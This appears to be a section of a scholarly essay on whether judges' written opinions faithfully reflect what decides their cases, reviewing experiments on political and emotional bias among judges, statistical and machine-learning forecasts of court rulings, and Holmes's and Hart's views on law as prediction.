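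Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, used experiments with serving Chinese judges to study how judges reason after being improperly influenced. In one experiment, a landlord was late in letting a tenant move in, and judges awarded the tenant more compensation when the case file described the landlord as having poor moral character. This resembles the invented case of the tenant's deposit, in which a judge's dislike of a rude landlord sways her ruling. Liu and Li found that judges could justify such results with a range of legal techniques, so a reader who looks for bias in the opinion will find ordinary legal argument.

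*How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2025) describes a court in Shenzhen where judges make an initial decision, a language model generates reasoning to fit it, and the judges revise the output.

### The same case in seven countries

A gap of 45 points among 32 people should be replicated before anyone relies much on it. Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues gave the case to judges in Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany and India for *Are There Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging* (2020). Including the American judges, they had 299 participants. They published the results in 2021 as *Judges in the Lab*.

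Across the seven countries, judges affirmed Vuković's conviction only nine percentage points more often than Horvat's. Chance would produce a difference that large about 6% of the time. The total includes the American judges, so the gap among the others was probably smaller. The more likely explanation is that the first experiment overestimated the effect, as small experiments with striking results often do, though American judges may be unusually responsive to a defendant's character.

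Outside the United States, the researchers added a third precedent, far stronger than the other two. This was the tribunal's own decision in Perišić's appeal, with the names changed, and it had reversed a conviction on exactly the same facts. Judges who read it affirmed the conviction only six percentage points less often than judges who read the precedent against the defense, a difference that chance could easily produce.

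Spamann and colleagues conclude that precedent moved these judges little, and not much more than the irrelevant facts did. Their results are less conclusive than that. They estimate the effect as an odds ratio, which compares the odds of affirming under one precedent with the odds under another, and their 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 4.0. An effect at the top of that range would be large, cutting the affirmance rate from, say, 85% to 59%. The case also left few rulings for any precedent to change, since about 81% of the judges affirmed, probably because the crimes were so grave.

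The judges who cited a precedent are the ones it would be expected to have influenced most. Among them, the difference between the hostile precedent and the disguised Perišić decision was 11 points, about twice the difference among all the judges, but it could still have been due to chance. On this evidence, a citation is at best a weak sign that the cited case affected the ruling.

*Precedent and Chinese Judges* (Liu, Klöhn and Spamann 2019) complicates these findings. It reports that 60% of the judges who read the disguised Perišić decision reversed the conviction, compared with 14% and 18% of those who read the weaker precedents. The 60% probably comes from only about ten judges, because the researchers assigned the Perišić decision to half as many people as each of the others. Still, the judges' reading habits also suggest that precedent influenced them. The computer recorded that they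 spent 13% of their time on the precedent and 4% on statutes, and that 68% opened the precedent first.

Yet only 29% of the Chinese judges mentioned the precedent in their reasons. China's Supreme People's Court forbids judges to cite ordinary past decisions as the basis for a judgment, and in surveys most Chinese judges say that precedent matters little to them. If the experiment is right, they left out an influence that judges elsewhere would readily cite. Opinions can therefore be unfaithful because of a convention about what judges may write, even when the judges have no prejudice to hide.

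### A car accident and a class of law students

Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, extended the test to ordinary American law, giving 61 federal judges 50 minutes each to decide a dispute over a car accident. They registered their design in advance, so they could not choose afterwards which comparisons to report.

The judges had to choose which state's law applied. In some files the court sat in Wyoming, which followed a firm rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. In others it sat in South Dakota, which used an open-ended standard that applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. The researchers also varied whether the accident happened in Kansas and both parties lived in Nebraska, or the reverse, and whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic.

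Sympathy had no detectable effect. With about thirty judges on each side of the comparison, Klerman and Spamann would very probably have noticed a gap anywhere near 45 points. But they also found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the rulings. They report that about 77% of the judges in the Wyoming version followed the rule. In a summary that Lutzi (2023) posted online, they add that judges who should have applied South Dakota's standard tended to decide as the old place-of-accident rule would have required.

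In a 2021 draft, Klerman and Spamann also reported that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to cap it. These judges may have wanted to see an injured person paid, and *Bias in Choice of Law* (Klerman 2023) reports some evidence that courts favor plaintiffs when choosing which state's law to apply. The judges may also have misread an unfamiliar statute. *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* (Holste and Spamann 2025) points out that researchers cannot assume the law explains whatever they fail to explain by bias. The absence of a sympathy effect is good news for judges, but it does not establish that the law they cited produced their rulings.

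*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared the rulings of 91 students at elite American law schools in the war-crimes case with those of 31 of the original judges. The students' rulings followed the precedent and had little to do with the defendant, while the judges' rulings depended on the defendant and had little to do with the precedent. An experimenter who had used only students would have concluded that the law decides such cases. Other researchers have since given the case to language models.

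Part of the difference may reflect well on the judges, who knew that neither precedent bound them, whereas students may treat any decision in the file as the answer. That would explain why the judges gave the precedent so little weight, but not why they split according to who the defendant was.

### Deciding alone on unfamiliar law

Only 7% of the American judges in the war-crimes experiment said they already knew international criminal law. Spamann and Klöhn wanted judges who were new to the field, because those who knew it would have noticed an altered precedent. But a judge who has never handled such a case has none of the trained instincts that Radin and Llewellyn thought guided judges in familiar disputes, and she may fall back on her reaction to the defendant. The car-accident result fits this explanation, but it fits equally well with the simpler explanation that the earlier gap was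 partly luck.

The judges were also short of time. The trial judgment, precedent and statute together ran to more than 50,000 words, too many for anyone to read in under an hour. One judge who deferred to the trial court wrote that the outcome "could have been completely different" with the usual time for review. The American judges' reasons averaged 94 words. A judge who spends three weeks on a twenty-page opinion may find that the argument fails and change her mind, as Justice Kennedy described. She has little chance to do so when she has only a few minutes to type a paragraph. *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu 2018) directly tested whether writing the reasons first makes a difference.

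Spamann and colleagues answer that single judges decide many real cases in about an hour, on a limited record and without a hearing. This defense is fair for routine rulings but weaker for the published opinions of appeals courts, which several judges discuss and a higher court may review. The researchers accept that precedent can be decisive. After the Supreme Court recognized a right to same-sex marriage in 2015, lower courts that had ruled the other way followed its decision. Those courts had a clear precedent and faced reversal if they ignored it. No judge in the war-crimes experiment faced reversal, and only those who read the disguised Perišić decision had a precedent so directly on point.

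Colleagues or a higher court might have persuaded some of the judges in the war-crimes case to change their reading of the law. They would have had to rely on legal argument alone, because the judges' written reasons showed no sign of the defendant's influence. Legal argument might not have settled the matter. One panel of the real tribunal reversed Perišić's conviction in February 2013, and another panel rejected its reasoning eleven months later.

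## Experiments on political and emotional bias in judges' legal reasoning

In the war-crimes experiment, the defendant whom judges treated more harshly was both a nationalist party leader and a man without remorse, so the judges may have reacted to his politics, his character or both. Two American teams have studied these reactions separately. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, found no sign that judges' political outlooks affect how they read a statute, but Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015), in *Heart Versus Head*, found that sympathy for a party affects judges' legal rulings.

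### How motivated reasoning works

Both teams draw on research into motivated reasoning, the usually unnoticed pull toward a conclusion one already favors. It differs from deliberate bias because a motivated judge believes her own findings, unlike the trial judge who admitted to Jerome Frank that he had tailored his. It also differs from simple error because it favors one side. A judge who overlooks a clause in a lease is as likely to hurt the tenant as to help her, and will usually correct the mistake when a lawyer points it out. But a judge who wants the tenant to win will tend to find a reason why the clause doesn't apply.

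The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in 1990 that people can't believe something merely because they want to. They try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and give up the conclusion they wanted if they can't. Motivated reasoning should therefore have the most influence where the law or the facts leave more than one result open. The English judge Patrick Devlin described how it might work in a trial. Once a judge has a view of where justice lies, the facts that agree with it seem more significant, so he writes those down and forgets the rest.

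Sometimes the motive is loyalty to a group. The Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group, traces this idea to a study of students from two colleges who watched a film of a football game between their schools. The students tended to think the referee was right when his calls helped their own team. Kahan and others later showed 200 members of the public the same video of a protest that police had broken up. Half believed that the protesters opposed abortion, and half that they opposed the US military's exclusion of openly gay people. Whether viewers saw the protesters threatening passers-by depended on how the supposed cause fitted their own values.

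Careful thought doesn't reliably correct this bias. Kahan and colleagues cite studies in which the people most skilled at slow, deliberate reasoning were also the most politically divided over climate change and gun control. Judges are better at such reasoning than most people. On a standard three-question test, 250 state judges averaged 1.23 correct answers, compared with about 0.65 for the public. One might therefore expect judges to be unusually good at finding arguments that convince them of the results they want.

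### Two statutes with a political detail

Kahan and colleagues gave two legal problems to 253 sitting state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. The first concerned a law against depositing "junk" or "other debris" in a national wildlife preserve. The defendants had left 400 refillable water containers in the desert near the Mexican border. In one version they were aid workers leaving water for people who crossed the border illegally, and in the other they were construction workers who would drink it while building a border fence.

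In the second problem, a police officer had leaked confidential information. The statute made it a crime to "knowingly violate" a ban on such leaks. The officer knew that the information was confidential but said he hadn't known that sharing it was illegal. The participants had to decide whether that ignorance was a defense. In one version, he had warned an anti-abortion counseling center that a job applicant secretly belonged to a pro-choice group. In the other, he had warned a center offering abortion services about an applicant from an anti-abortion group.

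Neither detail affects what the statutes mean. To find out whose politics the details might engage, the researchers asked participants how far they agreed with four statements. Two, including "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country", measured whether they preferred a society with clear ranks and roles or a more equal one. The other two measured whether they thought people should look after themselves or society should look after them. Participants saw the statements only after ruling on both cases, so that the statements would not prompt them to think about politics while ruling.

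The researchers expected people who favored hierarchy and self-reliance to want the aid workers punished and the construction workers building the fence spared, and people who favored equality and collective responsibility to want the reverse. Members of the public responded as predicted. In the first group, 77% found that the aid workers had broken the law, but only 41% found that the construction workers had. In the second group, the figures were 52% for the aid workers and 74% for the construction workers. The two differences average 29 percentage points.

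The table gives the researchers' estimates of this effect, meaning how many percentage points more likely a person was to find a violation when that result suited her outlook than when it went against it. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Group | Water containers | Police leak | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 29 ± 9 | 16 ± 9 | 22 ± 6 |
| Law students | 8 ± 20 | 15 ± 18 | 12 ± 14 |
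| Lawyers | −1 ± 22 | 5 ± 19 | 2 ± 14 |
| Judges | −6 ± 20 | −5 ± 14 | −5 ± 12 |

Clear majorities of judges found no littering in either version, and held that the officer had broken the law no matter which center he had warned. Where judges disagreed, they did not split by outlook in the way political bias would produce.

Kahan and colleagues also asked all participants to rate various dangers to society, and judges with opposing outlooks disagreed about global warming and legalizing marijuana much as the public did. The judges had political views, but evidently did not let them decide whether a water container is junk.

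The data make a bias as large as the public's very unlikely, but it is less clear how firmly they exclude a small one. The researchers calculate that their results are 20 times more consistent with no effect on judges than with an effect of ten points. The ratio is that high partly because the estimate fell below zero, probably by chance. An estimate of exactly zero, with the same margin of error, would have given a ratio of about four. The interval for the average still allows a bias of up to seven points.

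### Situation sense

Kahan and colleagues credit the judges' agreement to what Karl Llewellyn called "situation sense". Although Llewellyn had doubts about rules, he noticed that lawyers can predict most outcomes well. In *The Common Law Tradition* (1960), he explained this by a kind of perception that lawyers acquire through training and practice. An experienced lawyer recognizes a dispute as a familiar type, and the type suggests how to resolve it.

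The researchers connect this idea to the work of Howard Margolis, who studied how experts judge risk. Strong chess players win mainly by recognizing promising positions, because they have seen thousands of similar ones, rather than by calculating more moves ahead. A doctor likewise needs to recognize a few plausible diseases before she can know which tests to order. On this view, training directs a judge's attention to the legally relevant features of a case, and so away from the politics of the border.

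Judges' protection from political bias seems to cover only legal questions, since they divided over global warming. The researchers also considered whether the protection comes from the habit of neutrality that judges acquire on the bench, but practicing lawyers did about as well as judges, which suggests that training and experience in law are enough.

This is indirect evidence for situation sense, because the researchers measured how people ruled rather than what they noticed. A formalist could also claim the result as support. Every law student learns that ignorance of the law is normally no excuse. Lawyers who applied that maxim would have agreed, without any special perception, that the police officer was guilty. In the war-crimes experiment, law students resisted the irrelevant facts about the defendant better than judges did. Legal experience may protect people from some distractions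 but not others.

### A father and an assassin

At her Senate confirmation hearing, Elena Kagan, now a Supreme Court justice, said that judging is "law all the way down". Wistrich and his co-authors replied in a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, that it apparently isn't. Rachlinski had reason to suspect this from his time practicing law. A judge once asked him only whether his client was basically an 80-year-old widow, and ruled for her after hearing that she was.

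Psychologists would say that the judge relied on the affect heuristic, meaning that he used his feeling about a person to answer a harder question. To test whether this is common, Wistrich and colleagues gave hypothetical cases to more than 1,800 state and federal judges at training events between 2008 and 2013. The judges answered anonymously, and each saw only one version of a case.

In the largest experiment, judges read about a Peruvian man who had pasted a forged US visa into his genuine passport, and they had to decide whether this counted as forging an identification document. Half read that he wanted to earn money for his nine-year-old daughter's liver transplant, and half read that a drug cartel had hired him to track down someone who had stolen from it. His purpose had no bearing on what counts as forgery, but 44% of judges (102 of 234) ruled against the father and 60% (154 of 257)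 ruled against the man hired by the cartel. Chance alone would very rarely produce so large a gap.

The federal judges in this experiment also chose a sentence, where they could lawfully consider the defendant's motives. They could have confined their sympathy to that decision. They gave the father shorter sentences, but they were also less likely to find that he had committed forgery. Among the judges who set a sentence, 19 of 39 found forgery in the father's case and 36 of 57 found it in the other case.

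Wistrich and colleagues then asked 138 judges in New York and Canada about a man arrested with marijuana. The law allowed a medical defense if a doctor "has stated" under oath that the drug would help, and the defendant had obtained his doctor's statement only after his arrest. When he was described as a 55-year-old accountant dying of bone cancer, 84% of judges dismissed the charge. When he was described as an unemployed 19-year-old who had mild seizures and was on probation for beating his ex-girlfriend, 54% did.

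In *Why Choose?*, Maroney (2015) supports this research and accepts that the experiments offer strong evidence that simply liking or disliking someone can sway a legal ruling. But she thinks they present a false choice between emotion and reason, and do not address the wider role of emotion in judging. For instance, a judge's anger at a fraud may come from understanding what the defendant did.

### Why sympathy moved judges when politics did not

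The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Kahan and colleagues looked for cases where the same detail pushes judges with opposing outlooks in opposite directions. Their measure would not have detected pity for the aid workers if every judge had felt it equally. Wistrich and colleagues looked for a reaction that most judges share, such as greater sympathy for the father of a dying child than for a cartel's hired man. They found no significant difference between Democratic and Republican judges' responses in the forgery case. Both teams found little sign of partisan bias.

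Kahan and colleagues go further and argue that many of the sympathetic rulings were good law. Bone cancer plainly meets the marijuana statute's requirement of a "serious or debilitating" condition, but occasional mild seizures may not. In another of Wistrich and colleagues' experiments, bankruptcy judges were more willing to cancel a student's credit-card debt if she had spent the money helping her sick mother than if she had spent it on a beach holiday. The legal issue was whether she had meant to cheat the lender, and her reasons for borrowing bear on whether to believe that she hadn't.

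These objections to both experiments are fair, but they do not explain the forgery result, because both men did the same thing to the same kind of passport in order to enter the country illegally. Kahan and colleagues accept that some of the results can fairly be read as judges bending the law.

The forgery case also left judges more freedom. Overall, 52% found forgery and 48% did not, so a little sympathy could change many rulings. The police leak left much less freedom, at least for the lawyers, 82% to 95% of whom found a violation, depending on their outlook and the version they read. Kunda's account predicts this, because when almost every trained reader thinks one answer is better, someone who wants the other will struggle to justify it.

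The link between judges' politics and their decisions also depends on the kind of legal question. In a 1999 experiment, Richard Redding and Dickon Reppucci gave judges and law students research on whether the death penalty deters crime. Judges' political views were related to whether they would treat the research as decisive on the death penalty's constitutionality, but not to whether they would admit it as evidence. Wistrich and colleagues cite the experiment as a sign of motivated reasoning. Kahan and colleagues answer that constitutional questions require moral judgments, which liberals and conservatives may legitimately make differently. If they are right, a correlation between a judge's politics and her rulings does not by itself prove bias. But motivated reasoning may also shape a judge's sincere moral theory, and this experiment can't distinguish that from legitimate moral disagreement.

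There is less evidence that the type of court or judge explains the difference. All of Kahan's judges sat in state courts, but in the forgery case federal judges shifted by about 14 points, close to the 16-point shift among all the judges. Experience on the bench did not reduce the effect of sympathy in that case. Results for specialization were mixed in the marijuana case. Canadian judges who specialized in criminal trials dismissed the charge at nearly the same rate for both defendants (74% and 76%), while New York criminal court judges' dismissal rates for the two defendants differed by 43 points.

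### How far the Kahan result extends

Kahan and colleagues' problems about water containers and a leaked job application divided the public by 22 points on average, so the temptation was real. It may still have been too mild for judges, because a judge who knows the law needs a stronger temptation than a layperson to depart from it. The researchers did not test whether a more bitter dispute would provide one. They also maintain that their theory allows judges to disagree, as long as the disagreements don't follow the judges' politics. The water-container results support them on this point, because between a quarter and two-fifths of lawyers in the opposing camps found a violation, and their outlooks still had no clear effect.

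The sample may also have been unrepresentative. The judges were volunteers, and the researchers recruited most of them at judicial conferences with an invitation that mentioned the study was about legal reasoning. Judges who enjoy such conferences may be more careful than their colleagues, and anyone may reason more carefully when they know they are being studied. The researchers did establish that the 253 judges were politically varied and as divided as other people over social risks, so the sample was not made up only of moderates, but the judges could still have been unusually conscientious.

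The participants' situation also differed from that of Supreme Court justices, who choose most of their cases, often because lower courts have disagreed, and whom no higher court can reverse. In partial defense, the researchers argue that legal phrases such as "restraint of trade" require a judge to adopt some theory of what the law is for, so two justices may vote along political lines while each follows a legal philosophy she openly defends. That may well describe some Supreme Court disagreements, but an experiment on state judges reading two short problems can't show how many.

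### What an opinion might leave out

Neither team compared the judges' rulings with written reasons. Wistrich and colleagues suppose that the judges in the marijuana case could have given good reasons if asked. Those who dismissed the charge could have noted that the statute sets no deadline for the doctor's statement, and those who refused could have warned that defendants would abuse the defense. Wistrich and colleagues argue that many of the judges would only have been rationalizing a decision they had already made based on feeling.

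That is a conjecture, though the war-crimes experiment, in which judges did write reasons, makes it more credible. It also applies to fewer judges than "many" suggests, at least in the forgery case, where the gap implies that at least 16 in 100 judges would have ruled differently on the other defendant. If one of those judges had written an opinion that discussed only the meaning of forgery, it would have omitted a deciding factor. As far as the experiment shows, most of the other judges would have ruled the same way for either defendant.

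Judges sometimes mention their feelings in opinions, but usually to deny that those feelings affected the ruling. Wistrich and colleagues quote an Ohio appeals judge who expressed deep sadness at a "tragic loss of life" and then added that a judge must not let emotions influence the law. The sadness was no doubt sincere, but the judge was poorly placed to know whether it had influenced the ruling. By contrast, Justice William Brennan in 1988 credited empathy for people on welfare with helping to produce *Goldberg v. Kelly*, his famous 1970 opinion on cutting off a recipient's welfare benefits.

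If Kahan and colleagues are right, an opinion on an ordinary statute usually omits nothing important by not mentioning the judge's politics. But it can still misdescribe how she decided if she relied on situation sense. Llewellyn thought that judges often recognize the answer first and then use formal argument to help other lawyers see it too. Such an opinion presents recognition as deduction, so it is a poor record of how the judge thought. It can still name the facts that moved her, and it would then pass the counterfactual test, because changing those facts would change her ruling and changing the parties' politics would not.

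## Predicting court decisions without using the courts' reasons

An experimenter can change a fact in an invented case and see whether the ruling changes, but not in one that a court has already decided. Researchers who work from court records try to predict the rulings instead, and some treat a successful prediction as evidence of what influenced the judges. The idea that lawyers should understand courts by predicting their decisions is older than the realists.

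### Holmes and the bad man

In *The Path of the Law* (1897), Holmes argued that people study law to learn when a court is likely to turn the power of the state against them. Holmes, then a judge in Massachusetts and later a US Supreme Court justice, asked his audience to look at the law as a bad man would. The bad man doesn't share his neighbors' morals, but he wants to stay out of jail and keep his money. He wants to know what the Massachusetts courts will probably do to him, and doesn't care whether a rule follows from a principle of ethics. Holmes said he largely agreed, and defined law as "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". On this view, the duty to keep a contract is only a prediction that you will have to pay damages if you break it.

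Holmes also doubted that the logic in opinions explains their results. He wrote, "You can give any conclusion a logical form," and he thought a judgment about which policies matter more, often unconscious, lay behind that form.

Together, these ideas suggest testing whether someone can forecast decisions from facts that opinions never cite, such as which president appointed the judge. Success might seem to show that those facts, rather than the reasons in the opinions, caused the decisions.

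Holmes did not draw this inference, and his method of prediction gives little support for it. He expected lawyers to base their forecasts on statutes, treatises and reports of past cases, so they would be reading the courts' reasons. He says a lawyer doesn't mention that his client wore a white hat when making a contract, because the lawyer foresees that the court will act the same way whatever the client wore on his head. Holmes thus treats asking what would change the forecast as a way to find out which facts matter, and he expected most of them to be facts that lawyers already recognize as relevant.

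Luban (1997), in *The Bad Man and the Good Lawyer*, warns that treating Holmes as an early Jerome Frank distorts much of Holmes's essay, and that Holmes's taste for radical phrasing led him to overstate his conclusions. *The Descending Trail* (1997) lists the prediction theory and the bad man's perspective as distinct but closely related ideas. Predicting what a court will do is as useful to a tenant who wants to treat her landlord fairly as it is to a bad man.

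### Forecasting the Supreme Court

The best-known test of a statistical model against legal experts in predicting court decisions took place during the US Supreme Court's 2002 term. Theodore Ruger and colleagues, who published the results in 2004, had the model and a panel of experts predict the outcome of each case before the Court decided it. The model used six facts about a case, including which appeals court it came from, what area of law it concerned, and whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative. It ran these through decision trees, chains of yes-or-no questions built from the justices' earlier votes. It used nothing from the briefs or the precedents. The model predicted about 75% of the outcomes correctly and the experts about 59%, though the experts did about as well as the model at predicting individual justices' votes.

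A person could do nearly as well as the model by making the same guess every time. The Court chooses most of its cases, and it tends to choose those where it sees some reason to reverse. Surveying earlier forecasts in *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) notes that always predicting a win for the petitioner, the side that asked the Court to hear the case, is right nearly 68% of the time. In this term's 68 decisions, that rule would get about 46 right. The model got 51, but a difference of five cases in one term could easily be luck. The experts did worse than the rule, which suggests that they underestimated how often the Court reverses, but it doesn't show that the law they knew was irrelevant.

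In 2017, Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman published a model designed to predict U.S. Supreme Court decisions from any period. They used a random forest, which builds many decision trees from random portions of the data and combines their predictions. For each term, they trained the model only on information available beforehand. It was right in roughly 70% of about 28,000 decisions. Always predicting a reversal would have been right in 63%, so the model made about a fifth fewer errors than that simple rule.

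The same three researchers also studied FantasySCOTUS, an online game in which people predict the Court's decisions. The crowd's combined forecasts were right in 80.8% of about 450 cases. The cases differ from those in the other studies, so the scores are not strictly comparable. Still, they don't support the idea that a few background facts capture everything a human observer of the Court can know.

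### Forecasts that read the court's own account

In 2016, Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues studied 584 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. In half of them, the court had found that a state had violated someone's rights, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Their program used the words in the published judgments to identify the outcome with 79% accuracy. The section describing the facts was especially useful, and the researchers thought this fitted the realist view that judges respond mainly to the facts.

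But the court wrote that section and published it together with the decision. A judge who has concluded that a prison was inhumane has reason to describe the cell in more detail than one who has concluded otherwise. The legal technologists Masha Medvedeva and Pauline McBride therefore distinguish forecasting an outcome, which uses only material that existed before the judgment, from identifying or categorizing it. By their definitions, Aletras and colleagues were categorizing finished judgments by outcome.

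The problem is clearest in France, where one team reported accuracies of 97% or more on rulings of the Cour de cassation, the highest court for civil and criminal cases. Zambrano points out that this court introduces the appealing party's argument with one stock phrase when it rejects an appeal and a slightly different one when it overturns the lower court. A program can score almost perfectly by detecting which phrase appears.

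Medvedeva's objection refutes the claim that the program predicted the court's decisions, but the program's results may still support the realists. If a program can identify the winner from a section that is supposed to be neutral background, the judges may have written the facts to suit the result, as McLellan complained that trial judges do with their findings. They may also have left out facts that didn't matter once they had settled the legal question.

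In 2020, Medvedeva, Michel Vols and Martijn Wieling trained a program on only the surnames of the European judges who heard each case, and it predicted the decision correctly 65% of the time. They concluded that the judges' identities strongly influence the decision. However, the judge elected for the accused state normally sits on its cases, so the surnames can reveal which country is accused. Some countries lose far more often than others, perhaps because they violate rights more often.

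### Models of individual judges

Zambrano tried to isolate the judge's influence by training a separate model for each of thirteen French appeal judges and comparing them with a general model trained on the other judges' rulings. France makes it a crime to profile judges by name, so he replaced the names with dictionary words. The data cover 18,937 rulings on where a child should live after the parents separate, a question he chose because French law gives judges few binding criteria. A language model extracted facts from each judgment, such as what each parent requested, what the child wanted and whether either parent had a history of abuse. Conventional statistical programs then predicted whether the child would live with the mother, the father or both.

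The best judge-specific model scored 92.85%, and the best general model 82.63%. Zambrano takes the results as support for legal realism, because knowing the judge improved the predictions.

These percentages are F1 scores, not accuracies. An F1 score combines how many of the model's predictions of an outcome were right with how many of the real instances it found. Zambrano averages the scores for the three outcomes, so shared custody counts as much as custody for the mother, which is over six times as common. The 92.85% comes from a test on 63 rulings by one judge, whom he calls Orillon. Orillon sent the child to live with the mother in 41 of them, so always predicting "mother" would be right 65% of the time but would have an averaged F1 score of only about 26%. The fair comparison with that 65% is the model's accuracy, which was 95% (60 of 63).

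| Forecast | Accuracy | Always guessing one outcome | Share of the guesser's errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruger and colleagues, Supreme Court | 75% | about 68% | 22% |
| Katz and colleagues, Supreme Court | about 70% | 63% | 19% |
| Aletras and colleagues, European Court | 79% | 50% | 58% |
| Zambrano, general model | 87.5% | 68.4% | 60% |
| Zambrano, Orillon's model | 95.2% | 65.1% | 86% |

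Both French models did far better than guessing, but the ten-point gap between them is a poor measure of how much the judge matters, because the two scores came from different algorithms and different judges' cases. Zambrano also tested every model on the same judges' rulings. With the algorithm that had produced the record score, the general model did slightly better on Orillon's cases than Orillon's own model, by 88.59% to 86.54%. Orillon's model had dropped from 92.85%, a difference of three rulings, because Zambrano had changed the mix of outcomes in its training data. With the two other algorithms, Orillon's model scored eight or nine points higher than the general model.

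The results across all the judges are better evidence than the record score. In 31 of 39 comparisons, a judge's own model predicted that judge's rulings better than the general model did. With random forests, the judge's own model was better for all thirteen judges, by about five points on average.

Several things besides the judge's outlook could explain that advantage. Most of the thirteen sat in one city, so a judge's model could reflect the habits of local lawyers or the circumstances of local families. Each ruling concerns one child, and Orillon's 311 rulings came from only 154 cases. Zambrano set aside a fifth of each judge's rulings for testing. If siblings were split between the training and test sets, a judge's own model would have had nearly identical examples to learn from, while the general model would not.

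Most of the facts that strongly affected the predictions were ones a lawyer would expect. When Zambrano removed the parents' requests and the children's preferences, the general random forest's F1 score fell from 0.79 to 0.61. French courts may rule only on what the parties ask for, so under the law as written, a mother who requests sole residence should win nearly every time when the father requests nothing. Removing abuse, neglect, addiction and similar facts about the parents made almost no difference. Zambrano finds this hard to reconcile with the importance such evidence is supposed to have. But the judgments reported abuse by only about 7% of fathers and 2% of mothers, and a parent with a record of violence may be less likely to ask for custody.

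Medvedeva's objection also applies to some degree, because the language model took its facts from the finished judgments. Some of those facts, such as whether a mother was a fit parent, are close to the court's own conclusions. Removing that group of facts hardly changed the scores, so it probably did not inflate them much.

A study from the United States better separates the influence of judges from that of their cases. *Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments* (Mahari and Lera, 2024) uses 112,312 civil lawsuits from the federal trial courts, which assign cases to judges at random. Mahari and Lera confirmed that the types of case each judge received looked random. They then predicted who won from the judge's sex, experience, workload, past rulings and appointing president's party, together with the date and region of the case. On test cases balanced so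 that a coin toss would be right half the time, their model was right 56% to 65% of the time, depending on the type of lawsuit. It did best in civil rights, injury and prisoner cases, where its most confident predictions were right more than 70% of the time. Some of this accuracy comes from dates and regions rather than judges, but the judge's past rate of ruling for plaintiffs was consistently among the most useful predictors.

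### Why an accurate forecast does not reveal the cause

In an invented example, 200 tenants sue for their deposits in a state that bars any suit filed more than a year after the tenant moves out. The judge applies this deadline in every case, and nothing else is in dispute. Of the 100 tenants with lawyers, 90 filed on time, compared with 40 of the 100 without. A forecaster who doesn't know the filing dates predicts that every tenant with a lawyer will win and every tenant without one will lose. She is right in 90 cases from the first group and 60 from the second, or 75% of the total. Always predicting a win for the tenant would have been right in 65% of cases.

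Her forecast beats the base rate using a fact that no opinion mentions, even though every opinion correctly gives the deadline as the reason. Having a lawyer predicts the result only because people with lawyers are more likely to file on time. The six facts in the 2002 contest could have predicted results in the same way. For example, if one appeals court often misreads federal statutes, knowing that a case came from that court helps predict a reversal even if the justices care only about the statute.

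Random assignment rules out this explanation for facts about the judge, because it doesn't send the stronger cases to particular judges. Mahari and Lera therefore have good evidence that it matters who hears a case, but this doesn't show that the opinions are unfaithful. One judge may honestly think the law requires detailed proof before a prisoner's complaint can go forward, while another thinks it requires very little. Plaintiffs will consistently win less often before the first judge, even though both judges can state exactly why they ruled as they did.

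Mahari and Lera also made forecasts from the precedents that judges had cited in the first tenth of their cases. For 6% to 8% of judges, these early citations predicted later rulings better than chance would explain. Mahari and Lera call such influences extraneous, but the citations come from the judges' own opinions. They may predict how a judge will rule years later because the precedents she cited express a view of the law she really holds.

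High accuracy is compatible with both accounts of judging, because clear rules and fixed prejudices both make decisions predictable. A court that never excused a late filing would be very easy to forecast, and so would one that always ruled for landlords. Holmes thought that even under a despotic, whimsical emperor, people would look for some order in his decisions and find it. Poor accuracy is just as ambiguous, since it could mean that the judges are capricious, the law is vague or the forecaster has bad data.

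A forecast helps identify the causes of a decision only when the legally relevant facts stay the same while something else changes, as the counterfactual test requires. Court records seldom allow this comparison. They also tend to report the facts as the judge found them, so a forecast based on them leaves out fact-finding, where Frank thought most of the uncertainty in a trial lay.

### Hart's reply to the prediction theory

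The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart raised a different difficulty in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A prediction is useful to someone outside the court, but it gives the judge no basis for a decision. In the tenant's case, the judge has to settle whether a text message counts as written notice. A forecast that she will probably rule for the tenant doesn't help her, because it depends on how she answers that question, and she hasn't answered it yet. If the law were only a prediction of what she will do, she could not consult it to decide the case.

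A trial judge can partly avoid this problem by predicting how the court of appeals would rule, though judges on the highest court have no higher court to predict. The trial judge would still need to explain why the appeals court's likely view should guide her, and the usual explanation is a rule that lower courts must follow higher ones.

Hart thought Holmes had left out the people who use rules as guides. He contrasted Holmes's bad man with the puzzled man, who is willing to do what the law requires if someone will tell him what it is. Judges resemble the puzzled man because they treat a rule as a reason to decide one way and to criticize anyone who decides the other way. Holmes has a fair defense, since he was telling lawyers how to advise clients, not judges how to decide cases.

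Hart's argument shows that a judge needs some reason other than a forecast in order to decide, but not that this reason is the one she later writes down. A judge who rules against a rude landlord because she wants him to lose is also acting on a reason other than a forecast, even if she writes down a different one.

### Letting the predictor judge

If a program could reliably tell people what a court would decide, one might ask why the court is still needed. In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism* (2025), Kieffaber takes this idea further than most by imagining a new country in 2030 where human legislators write the statutes and a language model called Judge.AI decides every case. Before acting, a citizen can describe her plan to Judge.AI and learn whether it is legal. The answer binds Judge.AI, so if she goes ahead and someone prosecutes her, it will rule as it said it would.

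Kieffaber addresses his argument to textualists, who hold that judges should apply the words of a statute rather than the purposes behind it. He claims that every argument textualists make for their method, including that it respects democracy, is ultimately an argument for making the law predictable. Human judges make it unpredictable because they are biased, make mistakes and disagree about words that have no settled meaning. A single machine that always gives the same answer would remove all three problems. He argues that a textualist who rejects Judge.AI must therefore care about something other than the text.

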